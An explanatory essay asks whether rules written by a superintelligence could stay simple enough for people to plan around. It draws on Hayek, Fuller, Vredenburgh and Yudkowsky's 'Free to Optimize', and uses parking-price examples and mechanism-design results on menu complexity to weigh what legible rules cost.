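# Whether rules designed by a superintelligence can be simple enough for people to keep their agency

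## What people need from the rules they live under

A rule helps people plan when they can find out in advance what it requires and predict the consequences of their choices. Lawyers and political philosophers usually discuss this as part of the rule of law, the ideal that a government should act through known general rules and limit its own discretion. The same question arises for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could in principle write rules for people. Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, would rather it helped in that way and otherwise left people alone. They hope to protect agency, a person's ability to steer her own future through choices that make a difference and whose results she can partly foresee.

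No superintelligence has written rules for people yet, but parking in a crowded town centre illustrates the choice one would face. The designer of the rules, whether a person, an institution or an AI system, could charge two pounds an hour from eight to six and print that on a sign. Or it could compute a separate price for each car from the hour, the weather, the football fixtures, the driver's destination and several hundred other quantities, and revise the formula every night. Even if the formula led to clearer streets and busier shops than any price on a sign could, drivers couldn't tell before coming into town what parking would cost.

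Both versions are mechanisms, which are rules that turn what people do or report into what they receive or must pay. Only the sign is a legible rule, which people can learn and use in making their own plans. Would the best rules available to a far more capable designer look like the sign or the formula? How much would people give up by insisting on the sign?

### A fixed rule that nobody can foresee

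The formula has the form of a rule, since the designer set it before the driver arrived and it applies to every car. But someone deciding at breakfast between the car and the bus learns the price only after she acts, just as she would if an official set each price by hand. If the formula and the official charged the same amounts, her experience would be the same under both. The formula therefore doesn't give her whatever benefit general rules were supposed to have over a well-meaning guardian.

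This equivalence has limits. An unpredictable rule can still protect people from favouritism, because an auditor can run the formula again on yesterday's cars and check that nobody paid extra for having annoyed the council. That is much harder to check with an official. Unpredictability also comes in degrees, and a driver who parks two hundred days a year will learn roughly what the usual price is, even if she never predicts one exactly. But an audit after the fact comes too late to help her plan her day.

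### Hayek's signposts

The best-known argument for predictable rules comes from the economist Hayek (1944), whose *The Road to Serfdom* attacks central economic planning. Its chapter on planning and the rule of law centers on the difference between putting up signposts and ordering people which road to take. Hayek wanted governments to act by rules "fixed and announced beforehand" so that people could foresee with fair certainty how the authorities would use their powers, and arrange their own affairs accordingly. If the council publishes each night's version of the parking formula, the rule is fixed and announced beforehand, but people still can't foresee how it will affect them or plan around it.

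Hayek gave two arguments, one of them economic. Only the people on the spot fully know their local circumstances, and to use that knowledge in their plans, they must be able to predict what the state will do. They can predict it only if rules settle the state's actions regardless of the circumstances of the moment. A state that aims at particular results has to take all those circumstances into account, so it becomes unpredictable, and the more it plans, the harder planning becomes for everyone else. A superintelligence might know a great deal about local circumstances, which weakens the first premise. The rest of the argument survives, because a driver still has plans of her own and needs to know their consequences, however much the designer knows about her morning.

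Hayek's moral argument is more awkward for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will confine itself to good general rules. He held that lawgivers cannot be impartial when they can foresee exactly what a law will do to particular people, because in choosing the law they choose who gains. The law then becomes a tool the lawgiver uses on people rather than one they use for their own ends. Hayek therefore counted the ignorance of human legislators as a virtue. A designer that can pick excellent rules because it foresees their effects lacks this virtue, even if its rules are as short as the Highway Code. Hayek had no such lawgiver in mind and offers no remedy. The closest thing to a remedy would be for the people under a rule to know as much about its effects as the designer does.

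In the same chapter, Hayek says that whether the state should act or abstain is the wrong question. He accepted the inspection of weights and measures, which is state action, because traders can foresee it and plan around it. He also thought that rules are useful largely because they let people predict one another. For example, it doesn't matter whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, as long as they all do the same.

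### Fuller's eight requirements

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, turned the general ideal into a checklist in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Luban (2000), in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, lists its eight requirements: laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey in practice and constant through time, and officials should apply them as announced. Fuller taught the list through a parable about a ruler, Rex, who fails to meet each requirement. On the usual reading, Fuller concluded that a ruler who breaks these requirements has failed to make law at all. Luban prefers to read the book as an account of the lawmaker's professional ethics. On his reading, Fuller's model lawmaker is the lawyer who drafts a contract, drawing up a framework of rules within which her clients, not she, must live and deal with each other. Supporters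 of a rule-writing superintelligence want something close to this from it.

The parking formula meets most of Fuller's requirements. The council can publish the code, the prices need not be retroactive, the program returns a single price, anyone with the money can comply, and the machine charges exactly what the formula dictates, more faithfully than any human administrator could. The formula fails on clarity, and it fails on constancy because it changes nightly. If it were frozen for a year, it would fail only on clarity. A machine-made rule could therefore satisfy seven of Fuller's eight requirements and still leave people unable to plan, so clarity is the requirement that matters most when a machine designs the rules.

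Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects further problems. AI systems that draft at superhuman speed might replace rules faster than people can learn them. They might reason in ways that humans cannot follow, so that nobody could extract a clear standard from their judgments. They might demand standards of care that humans cannot meet, such as precautions against an unfathomable number of risks. And rules that adapt in real time would be neither general nor public. Kolt regards such rules as arbitrary power and no longer law, though he also grants that AI systems might make the law more consistent. All this is conjecture about future systems, but it shows that the failures Fuller attributed to a ruler's incompetence could also occur because a ruler is too capable.

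Fuller held that the eight requirements amount to a morality internal to law. Luban reports that most readers like the list but reject that claim, which was the crux of Fuller's long argument with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One reason to doubt it is that a tyrant who wants obedience also has reason to make the rules clear. Legibility therefore doesn't guarantee good intentions, and it leaves room for covert steering, which is choosing a rule for an outcome that the people under it do not foresee and have not been told about.

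### Vredenburgh and acting in one's own interest

Hayek and Fuller wrote about states, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh extends the case to any institution, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Josef K., who is arrested and eventually executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge, and then turns to a real case. In 2009, Washington, D.C. tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

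In Vredenburgh's account, these people lack informed self-advocacy, which has three parts. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan around them (for example, by collecting over several years the qualifications that a job requires), and challenge mistakes. The parts depend on one another, since it makes little sense to plan years ahead under a rule if nobody can correct a wrong result at the end. They also require different information. To plan around a rule, people need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcomes it rewards. To influence a rule or challenge a decision, they need to know the reasons behind it. Vredenburgh's example is the American regulator that in 2017 sought public comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. If the regulator had asked only whether providers should do so, without explaining what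 depended on the answer, most citizens could have offered nothing useful.

Vredenburgh addresses the problem most relevant to a superintelligent designer, which is that an explanation has to be both true and intelligible. A simplified explanation of a complex rule may leave out what matters, while a complete one is usable only by specialists. She would let institutions keep their complex procedures but require them to describe the rules at a high level and to provide experts whom people can consult for free, as welfare offices once gave claimants a caseworker to call.

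People can sometimes correct a rule's mistakes once they know in general how it works. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits, which treated yearly income as if people had earned it evenly across the year. Seasonal workers, who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, received debt notices for money they did not owe. Once public campaigns had described the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case. That error could be explained in one sentence, but a formula with several hundred small adjustments may be impossible to explain so briefly, and Vredenburgh accepts that some procedures allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions. She would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply when the stakes are high and an institution is distributing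 harms or entitlements. She is less strict about benefits, and would even let AI systems serve as the experts there.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar package for cases where nobody can explain each decision: stable published principles about what a system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons when much is at stake, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These measures would help a driver dispute yesterday's charge, but they would not let her work out tomorrow's in advance.

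### People already manage without understanding

However, hardly anyone has read the tax code or the terms of their own bank account, and few drivers could explain how anti-lock brakes work. People still plan careers and drive to work by relying on habit and custom, and they ask an accountant or a mechanic when those are not enough. If people can lead free lives amid so much that they do not understand, it seems odd to demand that a superintelligence in particular keep its rules simple enough to learn.

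Taylor (2023) raises a philosophical version of the doubt in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*. She argues that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract, and that it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes. Hayek's work also supports the doubt. He wanted rules announced beforehand, but in *The Constitution of Liberty* he came to stress that people constantly follow rules they could not state. Grammar is the usual example: most native speakers hear at once that a sentence is wrong but cannot say which rule it breaks.

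The objection is right that people do not need to be able to recite a rule or know its inner workings. But the people in these examples can predict what will happen when they act. The driver knows nothing about the brakes except that pressing the pedal stops the car, and she can plan around that. The native speaker cannot state the grammar but can almost always predict how others will understand her sentence. People living under the parking formula lose this ability to predict.

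Habits also depend on a rule staying the same long enough, and on people seeing the results of their acts soon enough, for them to learn from those results. A machine-made rule may not meet these conditions, and one revised every night would meet neither. Expert advice depends on prediction. An accountant is useful because she can say in March how much tax a sale will incur. If no human can predict what a rule will do, there is no human expert to consult. People would have only an AI explainer, an AI system that tells each person what a complex rule means for them, and whether they could safely depend on one is a separate, hard question.

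Taylor's proposal is the harder one to dismiss, because outcomes plainly matter, and for a small charge on a rare visit most people would take the clear street and not think about the formula. The two sides disagree about whether being able to plan has value apart from what the plans achieve. People who think it doesn't have little reason to care about legible rules as such, while those who think it does will want planning itself counted among the outcomes, which would remove much of the disagreement.

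### Four tests

Put together, these arguments ask for four different things.

1. People can learn the rule. Most of Fuller's list serves this: a rule that is secret, obscure or always changing gives people nothing to learn. Learning by practice counts.

2. People can predict how the rule treats their own acts. This is Hayek's fair certainty and the forward-looking part of Vredenburgh's self-advocacy.

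3. People can foresee what the rule does to society. Without this they cannot sensibly support or oppose it, and a designer who sees further than they do can steer them. Nobody can foresee everything, as Hayek insisted, so the test concerns broad effects, and above all those the designer already expects.

4. People can count on others knowing the rule too. Driving on the left is safe only because everyone else has heard of it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, makes something close to this a condition on governing power in general: the MINT Lab, in its summary of his paper "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", gives the requirement as power that people can widely know about and, if need be, challenge.

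A rule can meet some of these needs and not others, as the parking charge shows. The rate of two pounds an hour is easy to learn, drivers can work out their own bills, and they all know that the others have read the same sign. But few could predict how the charge will affect the town. It might push commuters into the side streets, and it might close the market in five years. A council with a good traffic model might know about these effects and not tell anyone.

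The council could instead announce that it will raise or lower the price on each street until one space is usually free. Anyone can learn this rule and predict that drivers will generally find a space, since that is its stated aim. But nobody can say on Monday what parking will cost on Thursday afternoon. This is the reverse of the sign, which let drivers predict their own bill but not the effect on the town.

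Or suppose the council writes privately to each household with its own fixed hourly rate. Every resident can learn her rate and predict her bill to the penny, but she cannot guess how her neighbours will behave because she does not know what they pay. Two families trying to share a car would first have to compare letters. The nightly formula is worst of all, because people know at most that the streets will be clear.

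People are least likely to notice a failure on social effects. A driver who cannot predict her bill finds out within the day and complains. Under the sign, her own dealings go smoothly for years and give her no hint of what is happening to the market.

### What simplicity costs

Legible rules may also be worse rules. The cost of simplicity is how much worse the best simple rule does than the best rule of any complexity, by the designer's own measure. Write V for that measure:

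cost of simplicity = V(best rule of any complexity) − V(best simple rule)

A simple rule can't do better than the best rule of any complexity, because simple rules are among the options. Requiring simplicity therefore loses nothing when the best rule happens to be simple, and loses something otherwise. Suppose a council setting parking rules cares only about the time drivers spend circling for a space. If the best possible formula saves ten minutes a trip and the best rule that fits on a sign saves eight, requiring simplicity loses two minutes. A more capable designer might find a formula that saves fourteen minutes and a sign, one no human had thought of, that saves thirteen, which would reduce the loss to one minute. Whether the loss grows or shrinks with the designer's ability depends on the problem. The loss also depends on what the council includes in V, its measure of value. If the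 council also gave weight to drivers' ability to plan, the formula would score lower and the loss from requiring simplicity would be smaller.

How simple the rules turn out to be also depends on how the designer searches for them. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever raised the score. For parking, it would test price schedules on simulated drivers many thousands of times. If the score counts only minutes saved, nothing in the training favours a schedule that fits on a sign. A designer who wants one has to add a penalty for complexity to the score or limit the search to short rules.

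## Yudkowsky's proposal: better rules instead of a guardian who intervenes

A superintelligence that limited itself to rules short enough for people to learn might have to give up better ones, so it would need a reason to accept that limit. Yudkowsky (2009) gives one in *Free to Optimize*, a blog post in his "Fun Theory" series, which asks what would make life worth living once technology had solved the obvious problems. He argues that help can harm the people who receive it, that the danger grows with the helper's ability, and that the least harmful help he can think of is a world with better rules. A commenter on the post asked whether people could understand such rules at all.

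### The argument from precedent

Yudkowsky starts with stare decisis, the legal doctrine that judges must follow earlier decisions. He had long thought it foolish, because later judges know more than earlier ones and nobody expects engineers to be bound by past designs. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, which is that people sign contracts and choose how to behave based on what they expect courts to do. A judge who improves on precedent in one case makes everyone else's expectations a little less reliable. On this view, the law exists to give people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures, and it isn't a judge's job to perfect the world case by case.

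One commenter pointed out that Hayek had made the argument earlier. Another offered a rationale unrelated to planning: a judge whose ruling will bind her successors has to think about the rule, and can't just favour whichever party she feels sorry for. A third thought the trade-off a bad one, since a system that puts consistency above correction will repeat its mistakes forever. This drawback would be greater for a superintelligent designer than for human courts, because the designer would have more corrections to offer. If it found a way to improve the rules, stability would require it to hold back, at least for a while.

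Precedent is also an awkward model for rules that people can learn, because although it keeps the law constant, every decision adds to what a person has to know. In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky conceded that modern legal systems fail the standard he proposes, since no one mind can know all the regulations. He doubted that even a lawyer who did nothing else could memorise the ones that applied to her personally. Courts can therefore follow precedent faithfully and still leave ordinary people unable to plan around the law.

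### Help that leaves nothing to do

Yudkowsky describes optimisation as squeezing the future into regions that one prefers. A person lives by her own strength when she does some of the squeezing herself, which requires her to understand something of how her actions lead to their consequences. A helper also squeezes her future in roughly the same direction, but a human helper leaves much of it open. A friend who gets her a job interview has not also worked out what she should say at it and whether she would be happier in another city. A superintelligence might work out all of that and leave her no decisions that made any difference.

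Yudkowsky sees two dangers in being helped. The help can be so strong that a person gets a good outcome whatever she chooses. People can also expect help so confidently that they stop trying, even where trying would still make a difference. As an example of the second danger, he points to rich children who never become strong because a hundred-million-dollar trust fund leaves them little need to. He cites no study, and he allows that some children thrive anyway. This is thin evidence about superintelligence, and he says himself that people have little experience of being looked after by something much more intelligent than they are.

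Yudkowsky remarks that announcing that one won't intervene, and then intervening when things go wrong, did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the American central bank. A superintelligent helper might tell this lie more convincingly, but people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. Yudkowsky would also rather start by changing people's surroundings than by altering people so that they keep trying under any conditions.

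### The million dollars

The broken link between choice and outcome is harder to see than idleness, so Yudkowsky explains it with an example about money. Suppose an AI wants a person named Ann to have at least $1,000,000. It knows her mind and circumstances well enough to predict that she will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250. She then earns the rest as she would have anyway.

Yudkowsky presents two opposing views, here called the optimist's and the sceptic's, of how much of this was Ann's doing. The optimist says that Ann made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the rest. The sceptic says that if Ann had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the full $1,000,000. Since she would have ended up with a million dollars either way, the sceptic concludes that her attempt to steer her fortune was an illusion.

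They disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine Ann doing nothing. The optimist holds the gift fixed, so an idle Ann still has the $250 the AI gave her before it left. The sceptic holds the AI's method of deciding fixed, and that method would have given an idle Ann more. The sceptic's reasoning comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize on the table. Players who leave the smaller prize reason as the sceptic does. They think the kind of choice they make determines what the predictor did, even though the box is already full or empty when they choose.

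Suppose a different AI gives Ann $1,000,000 whatever she does. She earns her $999,750 on top and ends up with $1,999,750. The optimist asks sarcastically whether an AI that gave four thousand times as much has interfered less with Ann's life. The sceptic says yes. This AI helps Ann more, because she ends up richer, but it constrains her less, because every dollar she earns adds to her total.

The optimist then supposes that the AI gave Ann the same million because it had forecast her earnings and wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. The payment and Ann's work are unchanged, but the total no longer depends on her. If she had been going to earn half a million, the AI would have given her $1,499,750. The table compares the three policies for cases where Ann would earn nothing, half a million, or the amount in the story.

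| Ann would earn | AI that wants at least $1,000,000 | AI that gives $1,000,000 regardless | AI that wants exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | gives $1,000,000, total $1,000,000 | gives $1,000,000, total $1,000,000 | gives $1,999,750, total $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | gives $500,000, total $1,000,000 | gives $1,000,000, total $1,500,000 | gives $1,499,750, total $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | gives $250, total $1,000,000 | gives $1,000,000, total $1,999,750 | gives $1,000,000, total $1,999,750 |

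In the bottom row, the AI that gives a million regardless and the AI that aims for an exact total do the same thing, so Ann could not tell from her own experience which one she was dealing with.

This worries the optimist because it seems to make what is good for Ann depend on a machine's private reasoning, even when the machine's actions and their results are the same. The sceptic accepts this, because a person who wants to live her own life cares how she got her million, even though nobody minds who cures cancer or how.

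A commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposed a tidier account, in which what matters is how the AI would have acted if Ann had worked more or less hard. Another added that the difference in results should be proportional to the difference in her actions. This account seems better than the sceptic's. On it, the AI's thoughts matter only because they determine what happens in the other rows of the table, and a rule can determine that too. Ann can't inspect a superintelligence's reasoning, but she could read a rule, and if she had good reason to trust the AI to follow it, she would know which column she was in.

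However, understanding the rule wouldn't be enough to give Ann her agency back. "Anyone with less than a million dollars receives the difference" is simple enough for a child to learn, and everyone under it could predict exactly what they would get. But it is also the first AI's policy, and people who earn less than a million gain no money by working. A legible rule lets people foresee the results of their choices, but it doesn't ensure that those choices make a difference. Two commenters gave everyday examples. One wanted fixed rules for unemployment benefit instead of an official who decides how much each claimant deserves. The other proposed an unconditional income for all, with people keeping whatever they earned on top, which is the policy in the middle column of the table with a smaller budget.

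Another commenter objected that even under the first AI, Ann's future still depends on her, since earning riches after receiving a pittance is a very different life from living in idleness on a fortune. The objection is fair, and it means the example shows a loss of control only over the outcomes the AI is aiming at. An AI that fixed Ann's bank balance could leave her free in everything else. The problem becomes serious when the AI also aims at particular outcomes for her health, friendships and work.

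The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that two people in the same brain state could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky replied that they could, in his sense of the word, because he was describing what is good for people, and it matters whether the woman someone loves is a real person or a puppet with no inner life. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters has no reason to object to the AI that aims for an exact total, as long as Ann never finds out.

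### Rules like gravity

Yudkowsky says that if anything in the world resembled a god, people would pray to it, since they pray even without one. But nobody asks gravity to make an exception for an aeroplane. People understand how gravity works and know that it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they use it for their own purposes. He therefore proposes that a superintelligence could give people a world with improved rules, "stable and understandable enough that people can manipulate them", and otherwise not interfere. He notes that he is only human and offers this as a minimum that any better idea should match.

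In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In a passage on how that could produce a pleasant place to live, he asked for a small set of universal background rules that people could understand, predict and learn in reasonable time. These rules would be apparent behaviours of nature, not legal regulations. One existing background rule, which he wanted to remove, is that people age, weaken and die. He expected a world run by the new rules to be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

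He repeated the idea in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions he wrote during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. There the superintelligence sets up a world that works by better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it. In both texts, Yudkowsky rejects building the idea directly into an AI. His reasons in 2004 were that such rules are guesses about what people want, that every addition to the design is another chance for error, and that the rules would be hard to remove later. He thought the AI should first find out what humanity wants, which might be something else. Even if the plan worked, it would not guarantee comprehensible rules, which are Yudkowsky's prediction of what people's better-informed selves would choose.

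The designer Yudkowsky imagined would also keep its reasons to itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he guessed that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. This silence may not make planning harder, since people can plan around gravity without being given a justification for it. But it would deny them the reasons that, on Vredenburgh's account, they need to influence or challenge a rule.

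A commenter on the 2009 post made a related complaint, that they wanted fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme that an AI had dreamed up. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 would be that the scheme comes from humanity's own wishes, and that the rules would change if people were going to hate them. This kind of answer did not persuade Hanson, who warned that many people would treat an attempt to put the world under such an AI, however well meant, as an act of war. Another difficulty is that if the rules change whenever people's idealised wishes call for it, they may change in ways that actual people don't expect, which the argument from precedent was supposed to guard against.

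### An objection in the comments

The commenter who questioned whether people could understand the rules doubted that improved rules could resemble gravity, which depends on mass and distance. The commenter thought the improvements people want would mostly be complicated criteria based on "surface abstractions", everyday concepts that can't be reduced to anything simple. The rules might be so complex that applying them would require intelligence.

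Another reader's wish list, which includes protection from asteroids, accidental death and unwanted suffering, shows the problem. A rule about asteroids needs only mechanics. But a marathon runner chooses to suffer at the twentieth mile and a torture victim does not, and the laws of physics don't separate the two cases. Something would have to tell them apart everywhere, all the time. The objector feared that people would end up in a world controlled by an alien, though fairly friendly, mind. It might then be better for that mind to seem like a person, since human brains are equipped to predict people.

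One reply compared the rules to judges. Most people find judges easier to predict than electromagnetic fields, because they can ask themselves how they would decide the case. Yet a judge's reasoning is far more complex than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, by an absolute measure such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce a thing. For planning, it matters more that rules are simple to a human mind than that they are simple by such a measure. This answers part of the objection well. "Don't frighten the children" would take a vast program to define, but anyone who has grown up among people can follow it. A rule against unwanted suffering might be easy to live under for the same reason.

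The reply concedes, though, that a mind smarter than any human would be less predictable even in this way. If the AI decides what counts as unwanted suffering just as a sensible neighbour would, people can predict it. But if it sees further than the neighbour, and lets a child fail an exam because the failure will do her good in ten years, its judgment is better and people are less able to predict it. People can also plead with it, which the comparison with gravity was meant to rule out.

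The objector insisted that rules from an alien mind might be simple neither in themselves nor to humans. The next reply was that this missed the idea, because people can understand rules even if they can't understand the process that produced them, and anything that understands humans can also aim to make its rules comprehensible. The objector answered, "Eliezer: Ah, okay, fair enough then," which suggests that Yudkowsky wrote the reply.

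### Comprehensible at what price

The objector gave in too soon, because the reply doesn't address what is lost by keeping rules simple. The reply is right that a complex process can produce a simple rule. A railway can use software that compares millions of possible timetables and then print one in which the train leaves at ten past every hour. Passengers need to know nothing about the software. Presumably a superintelligence could do the same for more important rules. But nobody could tell from the printed timetable how much better an irregular one would have been.

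In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had claimed that the systems people can break down into human-sized pieces are "a tiny subset" of all the systems with a regular structure. He was discussing the limits of human intelligence in general and did not prove the claim, but it is easy to check for rules in a small case. Suppose a council can set the parking price for each hour of the day to zero or one of nine charges. That allows 10²⁴ daily schedules. Suppose also that a sign has room for only one charge between two times, with free parking otherwise. A day has 300 possible blocks of consecutive hours, so with nine charges the council has 2,700 signs to choose from, or about three in every 10²¹ schedules.

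That is certainly a tiny subset, but its size doesn't show how much is lost by keeping the sign simple. If the town fills up once a day, from mid-morning to late afternoon, one of the 2,700 signs may work almost as well as the best possible schedule. But if it fills up for a football match at three and again for the theatre at eight, every sign will be badly wrong for part of the day.

The reply also conflates understanding a rule with understanding its effects. Suppose the new background rule is that people no longer age, a change Yudkowsky himself wanted. Everyone could easily learn the rule, and each person could work out that she will be as strong at ninety as she was at thirty. But people could not foresee the effects on society, such as what would happen to careers if nobody retired or to countries whose dictators never died, though a superintelligence might. The rule would still meet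 Yudkowsky's standard, which requires only that people grasp some of the relation between their own actions and the consequences.

Yudkowsky could answer that people have never foreseen all the consequences of gravity either, and nobody feels steered by it. But nobody chose the strength of gravity after looking ahead at how each life would turn out. A designer who did look ahead could choose, from equally simple rules, the ones that led to the outcomes it wanted, which is the power Hayek distrusted in lawgivers.

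### A month's reading

The comments on *Free to Optimize* contain one concrete proposal for how simple the rules would have to be. Under a constitutional provision, one person must be able to read the whole of the law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night and regular bathroom breaks. Another reader calls this "EY's rule", after Yudkowsky's initials.

That is a generous allowance. After eight hours of sleep and perhaps two for meals and breaks, a person has fourteen hours a day to read. At 250 words a minute, that comes to 210,000 words a day, or 6.3 million in thirty days, which is roughly ten copies of *War and Peace*. A citizen who read the law for one hour a week would need eight years to finish, and by then she would have forgotten most of it. If lawmakers rewrote a twentieth of it each year, reading that year's changes would take twenty-one of her weekly hours.

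A body of law could meet the monthly limit and still leave people unable to plan around it, so the limit is much looser than the small set of rules Yudkowsky wanted in 2004. Even so, he thought that modern legal systems fail it almost completely. He gave no word count, and any count would depend on whether it included regulations, local by-laws and binding court decisions as well as statutes. Another commenter recalled a custom, possibly Icelandic, of reciting the whole law aloud before a legislative session opened. At 150 words a minute, a speaker could recite 72,000 words in eight hours, a little over one per cent of the monthly limit. The commenters wondered whether a limit based on recitation might be too tight.

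Some of them doubted that any such limit could work, because the law has to cover so many situations. One claimed that the best tax code would fit on about a page, with a list of brackets and a few deductions. Another asked how income would be defined on that page and whether corporations would be taxed, and pointed out that the tax credit for low earners alone takes up several pages. If lawmakers leave such things out of the statute, courts and regulators have to decide them later, and the complexity comes back in a form that is harder to look up. A limit on the law's length would therefore have to count those decisions too, along with any program the law relied on, because a rule like "Each driver pays the amount set by the council's formula" is short no matter how long the formula is.

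Even the one-page tax code confused one reader. It taxed income between $20,000 and $40,000 at 20 per cent and income between $40,000 and $80,000 at 25 per cent. The reader worried that someone whose earnings reached $40,000 would owe the higher rate on all of it, and so pay an extra $2,000 for earning one more dollar. Another reader had to explain that each rate applies only to the income within its bracket.

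## Pricing two goods: how much a simple rule gives up

The comments on *Free to Optimize* left open how much people would lose by insisting on rules they can understand. Economists and computer scientists have worked this out for one kind of rule, the price list of a seller with several goods and no competitors. The setting is narrow, but the theorems compare simple lists with the best list of any complexity, so they apply however capable the designer is.

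The seller doesn't know what her goods are worth to any particular customer. She knows only how often each combination of values occurs, and she wants the highest average revenue. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, describe any rule she might use as a menu of offers, from which the customer picks his favourite or buys nothing. Each offer consists of a price and a chance of receiving each good. For example, a customer might pay £1.50 to get the first good for certain and the second with a chance of one in three. Hart and Nisan measure a rule's complexity by its menu size, the number of offers excluding the option to buy nothing.

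### A parking ticket and a swim

Suppose a council sells a day's parking and a swim at the town pool. Each is worth either £1 or £2 to a visitor, with equal chance, and the two values are independent. The visitor is an additive buyer, meaning that the pair is worth the sum of its parts to him. If the council sells the two separately, it earns an average of £1 per visitor from each, or £2 in total, because a price of £1 always sells and a price of £2 sells half the time. If it sells them as a joint ticket for £3 instead, it earns an average of £2.25, because three of the four equally likely visitors value the pair at £3 or more. *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Simple Mechanisms* (Rubinstein, 2015) uses these values in a larger example.

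The joint ticket loses the visitor who values each good at £1. The council might try to sell to him with a £1 raffle ticket that gives an even chance of winning both goods, which he would be just willing to buy. But a visitor who values the pair at £3 would also like the raffle, since it gives him £1.50 of expected value for £1, and the council would have to cut the joint ticket to £2.50 to keep him from switching. Average takings would fall from £2.25 to about £2.13. A little algebra shows that no menu of any length earns more than £2.25 with these values, so the council loses no revenue by selling only the joint ticket.

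The answer changes if each good may also be worth nothing. If the values £0, £1 and £2 are equally likely for each good, the council earns at most £1.33 whether it sells the goods separately or as a pair. In an example that Rubinstein takes from Hart and Nisan, a menu with three offers, either good for £2 or both for £3, earns £1.44. This menu, which would still fit on a sign, does better because a visitor who wants only the swim can still buy it, while those who want both get a discount.

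### When the best menu is endless

For some goods, the best menu has infinitely many offers. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for two goods whose values are independent and drawn from the Beta(1,2) distribution, in which the likelihood falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 1. Gonczarowski (2018), in *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality*, explains why. Each possible buyer can be plotted as a point on a square, with his value for one good along the bottom and for the other up the side. Under a finite menu, straight lines separate buyers who choose different offers. Under the best menu, part of the border between buyers who certainly get the second good and buyers who certainly don't is a smooth curve, which can't be made from a finite number of straight pieces. The menu is in fact uncountable, so even an infinite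 numbered list couldn't include every offer.

A simple rule gives up only a modest amount of revenue here. A single price of about 0.55 for the pair sells to about 60 per cent of buyers and earns 0.331 on average. Selling the goods separately, at a third each, earns 0.296. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, prove that when two goods have independent values from the same distribution, the best menu earns at most 1.2785 times as much as selling them separately. The best menu here can therefore earn at most 0.379, so the single price for the pair earns at least 87 per cent as much as that menu, which is uncountable.

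A seller who wants to get closer to the best possible revenue needs more offers. Hart and Nisan showed that for two goods with values between 0 and 1, related or not, a menu with on the order of 1/ε⁴ offers (that is, ignoring a constant multiplier) earns within ε of the best. Halving the tolerated loss multiplies that number by sixteen. Gonczarowski proved that for the Beta(1,2) goods the menu must have at least on the order of 1/ε^(1/4) offers, and that 1/ε² are enough under a standard assumption about how values are distributed. For a loss of 0.01, ignoring the constants, 100 million offers are enough in general and 10,000 are enough with the extra assumption, while the lower bound is only about three. These bounds are too far apart to settle whether a nearly perfect menu would be short or very long.

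A related problem shows more clearly how much complexity the last bit of revenue can require. A carrier faces a customer who privately knows how much a delivery is worth to him and by which of n days he needs it. Saxena, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2017), in *The menu complexity of "one-and-a-half-dimensional" mechanism design*, found that the exactly optimal menu can need 2ⁿ − 1 offers, while on the order of n²/ε are always enough to earn all but a fraction ε of the optimal revenue. With thirty possible deadlines, the optimal menu can run to more than a billion offers, but about 90,000, again ignoring the constant, are enough to earn 99 per cent of its revenue. Both menus are too long to fit on a sign, but nearly all the offers in the larger one are needed only for the last 1 per cent of revenue.

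### Goods with unrelated values

With many goods, the two simplest rules are to price each good separately and to sell everything as one bundle, but either can do badly. If the buyer gets a little value from each of many goods, the total is fairly predictable, so the seller can charge close to it for the bundle. Selling the goods separately would lose much of that revenue. If most of the value comes from a rare buyer who badly wants one good, and the seller sets a bundle price low enough for everyone else, that buyer pays far less than they would have paid for that good alone.

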